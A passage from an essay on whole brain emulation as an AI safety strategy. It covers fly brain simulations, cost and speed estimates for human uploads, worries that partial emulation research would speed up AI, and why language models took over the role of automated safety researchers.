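Most of the visible progress has been with the fly. After researchers mapped an adult fly's brain, another group simulated it with very simple model neurons and no body. *Notable progress has been made in whole brain emulation* reports that the simulation study's first author then joined Eon Systems, a company that openly aims at human emulation. In March 2026, Eon showed a model with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses walking and grooming in a simulated body. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) stresses that the model has no rule for changing its synapses,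 so it can't form a memory. The model is a very small version of the emulation davidad expected, which could act but not learn.

A larger map followed in September 2026, covering the nervous system of a male fly. Pinheiro (2026) reports in *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* that programmers had put versions of it into video games, trading bots and web browsers within weeks, but says that this is not mind uploading. In November, researchers at Stanford announced a plan to build a "digital twin" of the human brain by training a model on data they will collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether this is feasible or useful. A model trained on data sounds closer to a learned imitation than to an emulation, and the data collection would last until about 2031.

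The cost of mapping a mouse brain shows how much emulation now depends on AI. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that imaging the brain would cost $200 million to $300 million, according to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*. Having people check the automated tracing of its neurons would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. Better AI could remove most of that checking cost, so progress in emulation may come largely as a by-product of progress in AI, even though emulation was supposed to come first.

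Schons guessed that a convincing mouse emulation would cost about a billion dollars and arrive in the 2030s, and that a human one would cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. He thought the human date could be 20 to 50 years too early. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* adds that such forecasts generally concern emulating a few seconds of brain activity, not a particular person who can work for years.

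Even a very capable AI might not speed up uploading enough. The memo estimates that if AGI arrived tomorrow, the fastest possible programme would take about six months, and that more than a year is more realistic. Neurons grown for experiments need one to three months to mature. Researchers would then have to test the method on at least one mouse, and preparing and scanning a human brain would take another two to four months.

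### Partial emulations

A project that stops halfway could leave the world worse off than one that never started. An essay written since the 2025 report extends Bostrom's point about spillover into a general case against emulation research. Its author thinks the research would do harm if it solved between 5% and 95% of the problem.

The essay argues that researchers learn about the brain gradually, and that some parts of the problem will stay hard long after others are solved. Any method that can copy a whole brain will be able to copy a piece of cortex first. AI companies are better than anyone else at turning such pieces into products, and a project big enough to copy a whole brain would find it very hard to keep its methods secret. The essay mentions Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, where a neuroscientist has said that the company collects brain data to help discover the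 brain's "core algorithm".

The author admits that AI has taken little from neuroscience so far, and says this is because neuroscience hasn't got very far. That could be right, but it makes the argument hard to check, because the harm is supposed to begin only when emulation research starts to succeed.

The essay allows some exceptions. Connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, may be safe if it doesn't reveal how the brain learns, though the author holds this view only weakly. An emulation that can't learn might be both useful and easy to build. Partial results might be harder to exploit than they seem. And if another group had already discovered the brain's dangerous algorithms but not yet built an AI with them, an emulation project would reveal little that was new and might as well race.

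### Language models take over the role

The organiser of the 2023 dialogue noticed that davidad's plan resembled Superalignment, OpenAI's proposal to build an automated alignment scientist. Both would multiply the work of safety researchers by running them as software. The organiser thought an upload's values might be better guaranteed than a language model's, because an upload starts as a human.

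By late 2026, AI systems were writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and doing a growing share of their research. These systems already have several of the properties for which Salamon and Shulman wanted uploads, and creating them doesn't require a volunteer to die. A developer can run thousands of copies of a model, start each from the same saved state, put them in staged situations and use some of them to monitor others.

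The memo's estimates show a large practical difference. They measure computing in H100s, a chip common in AI data centres, and assume that one emulation running at about human speed needs 20,000 of them.

| | Emulation | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest availability | Mid-2040s | In use now |
| Number running on 20,000 H100s | 1 | 1,250 to 2,500 |
| Cost of writing 2,000 words | Several hours at about $40,000 an hour | A few cents |
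| Main reason to trust it | It is a copy of a person chosen for the job | Developers have trained, tested and inspected it |

An hour of an emulated researcher's work would cost between $8,000 and $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior human professional. If the world devoted 1% of its AI computing to emulations at the end of 2026, it could run about 20 of them.

The memo also expects emulations to run at no more than about five times human speed. A brain model has to update every neuron 10,000 times for each second it simulates, and all the chips must finish one step before any can start the next. At five times human speed, each step can take 20 microseconds. Updating the neurons takes about 11 of those, which leaves about nine for the chips to communicate. At ten times human speed, each step can take only 10 microseconds, which is too short even to update the neurons. With this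 limit, Salamon's uploads would get 20 years to think from their four-year lead instead of 4,000.

These figures deserve some caution. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* includes a note saying that the ideas are the author's own but that the AI model Claude mostly wrote the appendices, where many of the calculations appear. Computers built specially for brain models might also be much faster than chips designed for AI. Even so, emulations could become a hundred times cheaper and still cost far more than a language model.

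Salamon's argument about theory may even apply to language models, because their thinking takes so little computing power. By the memo's figures, they can do over a thousand times more thinking than emulations with the same computing power, if one counts a model's thinking as equal to a person's. The companies that run the models determine whether they are used to understand AI or just to build it faster.

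Only the first argument, that people already understand people, doesn't transfer to language models. An uploads-first project could choose someone its members had known for 20 years. A developer that asks a language model to do safety research has to establish that the model can be trusted with the work, which is much of what the research is meant to determine. Language models took over the role because they were available and cheap, before anyone had shown that they were more trustworthy than an upload would be.

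### Why support faded

The strategy drew two objections about timing. In 2011, the worry was that emulation research would make AI arrive too soon, and by 2026 it was that emulation itself would arrive too late. A person could hold both views, but the first is a reason to do less emulation research, while more money might help with the second.

The recent critics also disagree about spillover. The essay on partial emulations gives it as the main reason to stop. The memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AI forward by only about a day, because neuroscience contributes so little to AI and emulation is such a small part of neuroscience. The organiser of the 2023 dialogue had already suggested that short timelines might have made the objection moot, since powerful AI could arrive without any help from brain research. Concern about spillover probably discouraged people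 most between 2011 and 2014, when brain-based AI seemed a likely route to powerful AI. It matters less now that language models have got so far without copying the brain.

Funding has followed the same judgement. The memo puts spending on emulation, for all purposes, in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. It estimates that an extra $100 million would bring emulation forward by about nine days. This would help only if emulations were useful and a global moratorium were holding off more powerful AI, a scenario to which the memo assigns a 1% chance. The moratorium would also have to collapse during those nine days, to which it assigns a 0.3% chance within that scenario. If having emulations in time then lowered the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points, the investment would reduce the overall risk by about three in a million. The memo concludes that $10 million might still be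 worth spending, but not a billion. One reader who agreed with its conclusions remarked that almost nobody was reading it.

Davidad's doubt about usefulness doesn't fit under timing or spillover. Nor does the problem of learning, which the fly still has.

Doubts about loyalty played a smaller part. Bostrom wondered whether human nature was a good template, and the memo says it isn't obvious that even a perfect emulation would remain trustworthy in such unusual circumstances. But the memo's main objection is that uploads would come too late and be too expensive, which would defeat the plan even if every upload were perfectly trustworthy. The essay on partial emulations takes the opposite view of their trustworthiness, and gives uploads a solid chance of protecting humanity from unsafe AI. Neither had experimental evidence, because nobody has ever had an upload to test.
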